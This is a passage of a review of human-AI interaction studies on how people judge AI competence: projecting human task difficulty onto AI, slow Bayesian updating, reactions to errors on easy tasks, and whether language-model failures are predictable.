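People who meet a real AI system already have beliefs about its strengths, unlike players of the assembly-line game, who start with none about Marvin's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured such beliefs with tasks that participants could partly do themselves. They had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

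The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners. Two partners could therefore have similar records and differ only in what the participant believed about people and AI.

Participants who never saw the true scores expected an AI partner to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally good human partner when the partners were strong, and about 0.2 higher when the partners were weak.

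To find out whether people distinguish between an AI's skills, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as the result of the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions, and estimates both from many scores. The researchers applied it to the scores that participants expected their partners to get, comparing a model in which the partner has a single ability with one in which it has a separate ability for each topic. The second model better predicted the estimates that the researchers had held back for testing, for both human and AI partners, so people form beliefs about particular strengths and weaknesses.

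Participants expected an AI partner's four abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a human partner's, even after feedback, although the true correlations were about equal.

In the first round, participants expected the weaker AI partners to do about equally well on art history, video games and cities. As disappointing scores came in, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though they had underestimated the AI on maths and video games and the feedback should have raised those estimates. After four rounds, their estimates were still close to the AI's overall average. A user who reasons like this will stop trusting an assistant's maths after seeing it do badly on art history, and will keep trusting it on its weak subjects because it does well on others.

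Some bunching is reasonable, because by the last round a participant had seen only three scores on each topic, and luck can easily shift a score out of 12 by a question or two. But participants with a human partner had equally little evidence and kept the topics further apart, so caution alone does not explain the result.

Participants estimated how many questions the partner got right but not which ones, so the study measures something coarser than a mental model of competence. Because the researchers matched the AI partners to people, the study also cannot show how large the mistake becomes with a system whose strengths are less even than a person's. Believing in one general level of skill would do more harm with such a system.

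Kelly and colleagues also found that participants relied on their own performance more when predicting how other people would do than when predicting how an AI would do. Without feedback, participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected a human partner to do badly too, but they expected about the same score from an AI regardless of their own performance. Participants in this study therefore projected their own abilities onto AI less than one might expect, but their beliefs were still inaccurate because they assumed the AI had a consistently high level of skill.

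### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

People who use one assistant for several tasks may wrongly judge its ability at one task by how it did on the last. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 people recruited online. Each worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks, in an order that varied between participants: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

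Each task had ten rounds. In every round the participant either answered herself or handed the question to the AI. She then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

This error boundary is as simple as possible, because the AI's accuracy depends only on the task and participants always know which task they are doing. Even so, their beliefs about the AI on one task carried over to the next. If one person finished a task 10 points more optimistic about the AI than another, she started the next task 3 to 4 points more optimistic. The AI's true accuracy differed by 60 points between the picture questions and the grammar task. A gap that large in people's beliefs would become a gap of roughly 18 to 26 points in what they expected of an unrelated task.

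Biswas and colleagues set too strict a standard when they treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because, in their view, a rational user would start each task afresh. Some carry-over is sensible, since AI systems that are good at one thing are often good at others, and a participant who has just watched an assistant fail at grammar does not know that the researchers set its accuracy on each task separately. The experiment does show how strong the carry-over is, and that it can give a user a wrong expectation about a task she has never seen the AI attempt.

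The guess would do little harm if people corrected it quickly, but they did not. The researchers compared each change in belief with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. To do this, they needed to know how firmly each participant held her starting belief, so they asked what she would think if the AI's next answer were right and what she would think if it were wrong. Someone who says she would barely change her mind either way is treating her belief as if it rested on many past cases.

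If a user's initial belief about the AI's accuracy carries as much weight as n observed cases, and the AI's average accuracy so far, including those cases, is m, then under Bayes' rule a right answer in round t should raise her estimate by (1 − m)/(n + t), and a wrong one should lower it by m/(n + t). Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the required step). For example, a user might start the grammar task believing that the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten cases. After ten rounds with three right answers, Bayes' rule would put her estimate at 45%. At half speed, it would still be about 52%, while the AI's true accuracy is 30%.

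The exact fraction is uncertain. Many participants answered the hypothetical questions inconsistently, so under the strictest checks the researchers could use changes in belief from only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds. Errors in measuring how firmly people held their beliefs would also lower the estimate, making participants look slower than they were. The fraction stayed between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers replaced unusable answers with fixed assumptions.

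With self-confidence held constant, rating the AI's ability 10 points higher raised the odds that a participant would hand the next question to the AI by about a fifth. Ten points more confidence in their own ability lowered those odds by about a seventh. Wrong beliefs about the AI therefore led to wrong decisions about when to use it.

Within each task the researchers placed the AI's errors at random, so participants could learn how reliable it was on grammar but not which sentences it would get wrong. Whether people can learn to predict individual errors remains an open question for generative AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a 2026 experiment with 577 people and AI-made diagrams, did not vary how easily people could learn a jagged pattern of errors and leaves this to future work.

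## Experiments on mistakes that people would not make

Even before users learn where a system fails, they know which cases they find easy themselves, and they notice when it gets one of those wrong. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) describe two experiments on how such mistakes affect trust.

Participants detected targets, some easy to spot and others difficult, with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some people and on difficult trials for others. In the second, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or reported ones that weren't there.

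In both experiments, people whose aid had made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials than people whose aid had made errors only on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first experiment, people whose aid missed only easy targets disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid missed difficult targets disagreed with theirs. The first group's aid missed nothing on those trials, and it should have been very useful to them because its errors hardly overlapped with their own.

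One explanation is that when an aid misses an easy target, people take it as a sign of general incompetence, because they assume that a machine that cannot see an obvious target cannot see a faint one either. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to machines' mistakes, offers another explanation, which is that errors on easy tasks are more noticeable. A user who finds a target difficult may never realise that the aid missed it. If easy errors are only more noticeable, her estimate of the aid's accuracy should fall by roughly the extra errors she sees. If she infers general incompetence, she should also trust the aid less on cases where she has not seen it fail.

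### Why an easy failure counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, model how people infer incompetence. They assume that a person judges any agent, human or machine, as if it had a single ability level, θ, and each task had a single difficulty level, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They also assume that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easier, and that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is harder.

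The table shows how this works for someone who initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. The success rates are rounded values from a logistic curve, the usual choice in educational testing.

| What the person sees | How often a strong agent does this | How often a weak agent does this | Her new estimate that the agent is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 12% | 86% |
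| Fails a hard task | 50% | 88% | 64% |
| Solves an easy task | 98% | 88% | 47% |
| Solves a hard task | 50% | 12% | 19% |

A weak agent fails hard tasks far more often than easy ones, but so does a strong agent, so a hard failure does little to tell them apart. (The inequality that Dreyfuss and Raux print for failures runs in the opposite direction, apparently by mistake. The logistic curves they cite behave as in the table, and their predictions depend on it.)

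Human projection affects how a person judges the difficulty of a task for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty she perceives as λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A, where δ_H is the task's difficulty for people, δ_A is its real difficulty for the AI, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, she thinks every task is exactly as hard for the AI as it is for people. They derive the formula by supposing that she has only a vague impression of what is hard for the AI and fills the gap with what she knows about people. On this account, projection is a sensible response to poor information.

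It misleads her when a task's difficulty for people differs from its difficulty for the AI. If an AI is equally likely to fail on tasks that people find easy and tasks they find hard, both failures in the table are equally informative, and she should react to them the same way.

### Predicting ChatGPT's maths answers

Dreyfuss and Raux tested for projection using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. They measured a problem's human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, and gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT got 82% right. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of human difficulty.

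In the experiment, 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered each of ten problems correctly, and 911 others did the same for ChatGPT. Participants also tried the problems themselves, and they earned money for both good answers and accurate estimates.

For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, participants' estimates of the chance of success fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its true success rate hardly varied. Their average estimate of 80% was very close to its true overall accuracy, but they were wrong about where it would fail.

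It is less clear how strongly participants projected. The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people, which could mean that they projected only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux think participants may instead have projected almost fully while believing that machines are better at maths. They point to the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, whose estimates for people fell at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT (3.5 points). But a flatter slope is to be expected from that group, because estimates close to 100% have little room to vary.

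Many participants expected perfection from ChatGPT. Of the estimates for it, 43% were exactly 100%, compared with 14% for people. This fits the "perfect automation" schema discussed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study of automated aids. According to this schema, people expect machines to be flawless, which may be why they often underestimate one that makes mistakes.

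In the other half of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one of the ten hardest problems, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, and then estimated again. In the researchers' regressions, a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

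The "easy failure" effect, which is closest to what Madhavan and colleagues found, was therefore the weaker part of the result. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one task to a similar one. Participants were always predicting a hard problem, so a failure on an easy problem may have seemed less relevant, even if it was stronger evidence that ChatGPT lacked ability.

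Whether the participants made a mistake depends on the AI. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, which was a fair guess before seeing any evidence and would have been about right for some other AI. ChatGPT's accuracy did not follow human difficulty, but this result comes from one 2023 model, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not extend it to language models in general. They claim that people use human difficulty as a guide even where it does not predict the AI's performance.

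### All-or-nothing adoption

People can correct a bad guess if they see enough results, so Dreyfuss and Raux ask what happens when someone who projects difficulty uses an AI for a long time. They imagine a firm that chooses a person or an AI for each of two types of task, one easy for people and one hard. The firm knows how good people are but learns about the AI only from the tasks it gives the AI. The researchers then look for stable situations, called Berk–Nash equilibria, in which the firm's choice is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the best available fit to the results of that choice.

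In one experiment, people solve 78% of the easy "blue" problems and 23% of the hard "green" ones, while the AI solves 66% of each. The best policy is to use people for blue problems and the AI for green ones. Suppose a manager does this and projects fully, meaning she assumes that problems that are hard for people are equally hard for the AI. She sees the AI beat people by a wide margin on green problems, concludes that it has more ability, and expects it to beat them on blue ones too, so she switches the blue problems to the AI. If she had used the AI only on blue problems, she would have seen it do worse than people and decided against using it for green ones.

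Under full projection, using the AI for only one type of task is never stable, even when it is the most profitable choice. Not using it at all is always stable, because a manager who never tries the AI gets no results that could change her mind. Gans's model has a similar abstention trap, in which cautious users never find out that the AI has improved.

Using the AI for everything is stable if its two success rates are high enough together. With a logistic curve and equal numbers of blue and green problems, the AI's two rates must add up to more than the two human rates, and here they do (132 against 101). The manager would then end up believing that the AI solves about 90% of blue problems and 42% of green ones.

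The manager could see that this belief is wrong. If she gives the AI 30 problems of each colour, she will see about 20 successes on blue, where she expected 27. The theorem assumes a manager who keeps blaming luck and never questions whether what is hard for people is hard for the AI. Anyone who counted successes by colour would find the right policy. In this example, full adoption is also not much worse than the best policy, and far better than never using the AI. Over ten problems of each colour, it yields about 13.2 right answers, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for people alone.

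Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 problems, 30 of each colour, in random order. For each problem, participants picked either a person or the AI to solve it and saw whether their pick succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour, for larger stakes. For 59 participants the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58 it was a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like version to encourage projection.

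At the end, 34% of participants with Morgan used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The best policy was chosen by 55% of participants with Morgan and 73% of those with the black box. Most people avoided the all-or-nothing outcome even with Morgan, so the theorem describes how a minority tended to behave.

These groups are small, and they came from a second round of data collection. In the first round, with 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption, but it did not lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which colour was hard for people, and ran the study again with the labels "grade school" and "high school". The evidence for the rise from 55% to 73% therefore comes from 117 people, with a p-value of 0.046.

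The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, and they handed it fewer problems during practice. These differences could have reduced full adoption even if projection had not changed. The gap in full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations. With Morgan, people who thought the AI was good at one colour tended to think it was good at the other, but with the black box, people's final beliefs about the two colours were unrelated. This is better evidence than the adoption gap that the black box helped people see the two kinds of problem separately.

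### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the idea on a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of prepared answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless to her, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

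The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents recruited online rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the two answers were equally useless but one mistake was clearly more reasonable than the other.

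The experiment involved 905 current or expecting parents. Everyone read the same three successful conversations and then two failures. For 451 people, the failures were the more reasonable mistake from each pair, and for the other 454 they were the less reasonable one. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the less reasonable mistakes, and the drop in expected accuracy was 80% larger. When participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 49% chose the chatbot after the more reasonable mistakes and 39% after the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second used it.

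Because the researchers had matched the answers for usefulness, the choice of link is good evidence that the kind of mistake matters to people, but it is weaker evidence that people were wrong to care. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that odd mistakes are a poor guide to Dewey's quality because parents rate most of its answers as very useful. But odd mistakes could still be a warning sign even if the average answer is good. A user who gets an answer about baby food when she asks about car seats might reasonably suspect that Dewey will badly mismatch other questions phrased like hers. To show that she is mistaken, the researchers would have had to check whether users who see odd mistakes later get worse answers than users who see reasonable mistakes.

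### A null result with diagrams

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026) did not find the same aversion to errors on easy tasks, though the researchers had expected to. The 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. For half of the participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for the rest they were on the most complex.

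Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed half the time, and who cares only about her average payoff, should bid 25 cents.

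More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen failures on hard ones (25 cents; p = 0.16).

The bids were not very sensitive to the tool's performance. Between the lowest and highest error rates, the tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points, which should lower the value of using it by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions in this part, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered every bid and hidden some of what they thought of the tool. Because bids responded so weakly, the data are compatible with easy errors lowering them by two or three cents, about as much as two further failures did.

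Averaging the bids creates another problem. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex. People who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for those and more for complex ones, and people who had learned the opposite pattern should do the reverse. If everyone learned the pattern perfectly, the two groups could have nearly the same average bid. A null result in the average bid is therefore to be expected whether people ignored which diagrams the tool failed on or learned it very well.

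Participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them fell more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The reported standard errors for these small subgroups are about as small as those for the whole sample, so the significance of the subgroup results is probably overstated.

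The researchers explain the result by separating two properties of a jagged frontier. Alignment is how well the frontier matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about where it lies. A calculator, unlike any person, is excellent at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, yet people use it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are right needs fewer examples. Users can also reach clarity through experience, or because the pattern is obvious.

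In the diagram experiment, both error patterns followed complexity and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the error boundary was probably about equally clear to both groups. The researchers predict, but did not test, that errors tied to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a label, would put people off more than errors on easy tasks do.

### Noticing an error and generalising from it

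In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), 225 people judged whether sentences from product descriptions had the right label, "jacket" or "laptop". The researchers had already asked other people to sort the sentences, so they knew which were easy, difficult or impossible to label. Three invented classifiers each got 22 of 30 sentences right (73%) and made all eight mistakes on one of these kinds of sentence.

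Participants estimated the classifier's accuracy at 66% when its mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones. They never learned the correct labels, and several said they accepted the classifier's label whenever they were in doubt. They agreed with 67% of its labels on the impossible sentences, although only two out of ten were correct.

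People who had seen the easy mistakes agreed with 64% of all the classifier's labels and estimated its accuracy at 66%. They seem to have counted the errors they saw without adding a penalty for how obvious the errors were. Their doubts did not spread to the difficult sentences, where the labels were correct and they accepted 91% of them, compared with 90% among people whose classifier had failed on the impossible sentences. This is quite different from what Madhavan and colleagues saw on their difficult trials.

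The two studies are not directly comparable, though. Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants who or what had produced the labels, so participants had no particular machine to lose trust in, and they judged the labels without having to rely on them. The experiment shows that noticing mistakes can produce a difference in perceived accuracy without any inference about ability, but it cannot show that people draw no such inference when they know they are working with an automated aid.

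People who did know they were judging an AI also seemed to rate each error on its own. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw sequences of images of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected, and rated the AI's work from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 for perfect detection, 66.2 when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain sight.

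The obvious misses lowered ratings more, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all. Part of the remaining 12 points may be due to distance rather than obviousness, because the people missed in plain sight tended to be closer to the train. Danger had the largest effect of anything Müller measured. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks just ahead of the train, the average rating was 36.3, compared with 81.9 for one far away and off the tracks. Participants had been told that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people.

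If obvious misses made people doubt the AI's general ability, they should also have made people rate its other mistakes more harshly. When Müller replaced the obvious misses with false alarms in the second experiment, the rating for hard-to-see misses barely changed (65.3). Participants also rarely reasoned about what the AI should be capable of in their written explanations. However, Müller asked them to rate each sequence separately, which discourages generalising, and they did not have to decide whether to rely on the AI for the next one.

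Errors also lower trust less when the user can catch them. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick out which of two pictures they had seen before, over 40 trials. In each trial, the person chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again, learned whether the final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the final answer was also wrong. It fell only marginally further if the person's first answer had been right.

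A person who finds a case easy will usually overrule a wrong recommendation and still get the right answer. Such errors look bad but do little damage, and in this experiment the damage mattered more than how bad they looked. Answering correctly without help is only a rough sign that a trial was easy, since a guess between two pictures is right half the time. Even so, the result suggests that easy errors may put people off less when they can correct the output than when, as with Dewey, they can only accept or reject it.

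### What separates the positive results from the null

Easy errors can affect what people do, as well as what they say about a system, even when money is involved. Dreyfuss and Raux paid participants for accurate predictions about ChatGPT and for good decisions about whom to delegate to. Both varied with how hard a task was for humans or with whether the system looked human-like. Madhavan and colleagues also found that easy errors changed how often people disagreed with the aid. In the diagram study, easy errors changed what people said about the system but not what they bid. A bid may be a poor measure of a person's view of the tool, because it also depends on her confidence in her own instructions and her attitude to risk.

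The medium explains the mixed results even less. Easy errors lowered ratings both for sentences about jackets and for images of railway tracks, and the null result came from diagrams.

How much of the pattern people see is a better candidate explanation. People in the maths study saw only one result before updating, and the parents saw only two failures, so they had to rely on what such a failure would mean in a person. The diagram group saw ten results and then a summary of them, so they could rely less on guesswork and more on a count. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a third of the people who worked with Morgan still used it for both colours after 60 rounds with the colours marked.

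The gap between "easy" and "hard" tasks probably matters too. In the maths study, ChatGPT failed easy problems that about 9% of people get wrong and hard problems that 77% get wrong. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, with at most one extra branch or loop. People need longer to draw the larger ones but would hardly ever fail, so a mistake on a three-box diagram may not have seemed much stranger than a mistake on a seven-box one. An experiment with the same bidding method and tasks that most people cannot do would be a fairer test of projection.

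*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of automated aids, points out that task difficulty also affects how much people want help. People rely on an aid more when a task seems hard, sometimes even when they would do better alone. But an aid also tends to make more errors on hard tasks, and those errors reduce trust if people can see them. Studies of easy and hard errors can therefore get different results depending on whether participants can see the hard errors and whether they need help with the tasks on which the researchers measure reliance. Madhavan and colleagues measured reliance on difficult trials, where a wrong belief about the aid can do the most harm, while the diagram study averaged over simple and complex trials.

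Expectations may also have changed since 2006. In the diagram study, easy errors lowered bids mainly among people who pay little attention to news and stories about AI. People who follow AI more closely may have heard often that these systems fail at simple tasks, and so no longer take such a failure as a sign that the system is bad at everything else. That analysis was exploratory, and people who follow AI news closely differ from others in many ways besides what they have heard about its mistakes.

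## People's predictions compared with models' actual failures

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people guessed ChatGPT's overall accuracy on maths problems almost exactly but misjudged where it would fail. Their study covered one model and one school subject. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares people's expectations with the answers of eight language models on 79 kinds of task, from high-school chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

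### From one answer to the next

People can't test a general-purpose model on everything before using it, so they ask it a few questions and guess from its answers how it will do on the rest. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. It takes two questions and the model's answer to the first, and outputs the probability a person assigns to the model answering the second correctly.

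They explain why it matters with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second also answers every question about multivariable calculus correctly but none about single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is therefore at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who tries the first sees that it can only do arithmetic and asks it nothing else. A user who tries the second may conclude that it can do maths and give it all three kinds of question. The second model, though more capable, then answers a smaller share of its users' questions correctly.

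Whether the second model leaves its user worse off depends on how much she loses for a wrong answer. Suppose she has ten questions of each kind, and the first model gives her ten right answers while the second gives her twenty right and ten wrong. If she loses as much for a wrong answer as she earns for a right one, the two models are worth the same to her. In the assembly-line game, which pays 4 cents for a right answer and deducts 16 for a wrong one, she would earn 40 cents with the first model and lose 80 with the second.

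Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the better model gets at least one question wrong and the worse model gets at least one right. In the proof, people ask the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. This proof establishes very little about real users, so the researchers ran a survey.

Researchers recruited English speakers on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants rated the chance that a language model would correctly answer a question from a standard test for such models. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their rating. The researchers did not name any model. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the study collected 18,972 judgements in total.

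For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's view of how it would do on the other. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a TV sitcom, for example, has no particular reason to revise her view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore worked in stages. After each one, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's views, and they showed later participants more of those pairs. The data are not a random sample of how people generalise, but they contain many more cases in which people changed their views.

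People revised their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT's predictions, which follow the survey in this respect, give a wrong answer an average 46% chance of changing someone's mind about the next question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to a basic question about colours did little to change people's expectations on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to change their minds. Dreyfuss and Raux's model of ability predicts this, and one participant explained a revision with the words "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings of single examples do not hold in every case.

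People's revisions were consistent enough for a program to learn. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule that used only whether the first answer was right would be correct 60% of the time, and guessing 50%.

### How far the expectations were off

To check whether people's consistent guesses were also correct, the researchers gave the same sample of 500 question pairs to each of eight language models. They used BERT to estimate, from a model's success or failure on the first question, what a person would believe about the second, and then compared that estimate with the model's actual answer.

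Their score is high when people expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails. If q is the belief that the model will be right, a right answer adds q to the score and a wrong answer adds α(1 − q), where α is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. The researchers divide by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1. A user with a given α should hand a question to the model only if q is at least α/(1 + α). This is the threshold for accepting an answer, c/(b + c), in different notation. The table gives the scores of four of the eight models at four thresholds.

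| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

At thresholds of 50% and 90%, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, but at 99% it came last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. However, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold, so GPT-4 trailed the best model by only 0.013.

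The gap looks even smaller when the scores are converted into people's beliefs. At a 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average chance of failure that people assigned to the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means that they gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. For Alpaca, a far weaker model, they gave about 61%. People seem to have been about equally bad at predicting any model's failures.

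The 50% row is also misleading because GPT-4's lead could come entirely from being right more often, without people predicting it any better. Someone who gave every model a 62% chance of being right on every question would show no knowledge of where any of them fails. She would still score 0.57 with a model that is right 79% of the time and 0.47 with one that is right 36% of the time. Those scores match the ones for GPT-4 and Alpaca, and both accuracies are plausible for the two models.

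A better model might attract slightly more false confidence because it is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the second, even when the model fails it. This effect seems likely to be real, but if GPT-4 failed about a hundred of the 500 second questions, a difference of 0.013 could also be chance.

Vafa and colleagues used a fitted model to estimate what people expect after seeing a single answer, and the language models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. They acknowledge that people in practice generalise from more than one answer, and may do so differently as they get to know language models. Someone who uses an assistant every day has seen thousands of its answers.

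A smaller experiment in the same paper is, to my mind, the better evidence that language models are hard to predict.

Participants again saw one answer and predicted whether a second would be right, this time only on high-school chemistry and logical deduction. The researchers told them that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. When a person had given the answers, the more confident participants were, the more often the second answer was right. With language models, this link was much less clear. Participants did not know who had answered, so prejudice about AI cannot explain the difference. Their expectations about which answers would be right or wrong together fit the people but not the models. However, only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the test covered only two subjects.

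Some of the models' failures would have been hard to guess. Llama-2 (70B) solved an economics question about spending and saving but got a sum with a few brackets wrong. It worked out footballers' positions after they swapped places but failed on a puzzle with nearly the same wording. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which narrator had clearly done wrong, one who stabbed somebody in the heart or one who took away his son's games. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples may be odder than the typical failure.

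### Do errors fall on the questions that people find hard?

A user who knows nothing else about a model might expect it to fail on hard questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA series and BLOOM, which was built by an open scientific collaboration. The questions covered sums, anagrams, geography, science and everyday text editing. The researchers worded each question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers. They also asked people how likely the average person was to fail at such questions, and used the estimates to place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100.

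On average, difficulty for people was a good guide to models' accuracy, which fell as questions got harder. But in almost every case, the researchers found no level of difficulty below which a model stopped making mistakes. The exception was GPT-4, which answered science questions nearly perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level.

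A model's errors can correlate well with difficulty without giving users a usable boundary. Zhou and colleagues measure how clear the boundary is with an index that is highest when a model gets everything right up to some difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions scored lower on this index than the raw versions, although they gave more right answers.

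Older models also often failed in ways that were easy to recognize, such as continuing the text irrelevantly instead of answering. In later models, plausible wrong answers largely replaced these non-answers, and the remaining non-answers did not become much more common on harder questions.

In a hypothetical example, an old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and gives no usable answer to the other 30. A newer model gets 70 right and 30 wrong. With the payoffs of the assembly-line game, a user who accepts every usable answer gains 80 cents with the old model and loses 2 dollars with the new one.

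A user can avoid the loss from a wrong answer if she notices it. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues had people mark models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Participants often marked wrong answers as correct, including on questions they could recognise as hard. Such mistakes were rare only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which are quick to check. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so a chemist would presumably have caught more of the chemistry errors.

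"Less reliable" in the title depends on a particular definition of reliability, since the later models were right more often and their answers varied less with the wording of a question. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses the study as an example of how an overall accuracy score does not show whether not answering is acceptable for a given use, or whether whoever checks the answers will notice the mistakes.

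### What newer tests have found about difficulty

The models discussed above are all out of date. Zhou and colleagues later collected chats in which three models from 2024, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, made the same kinds of mistake. They picked the chats by hand, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the mistakes were, and these models are now out of date too.

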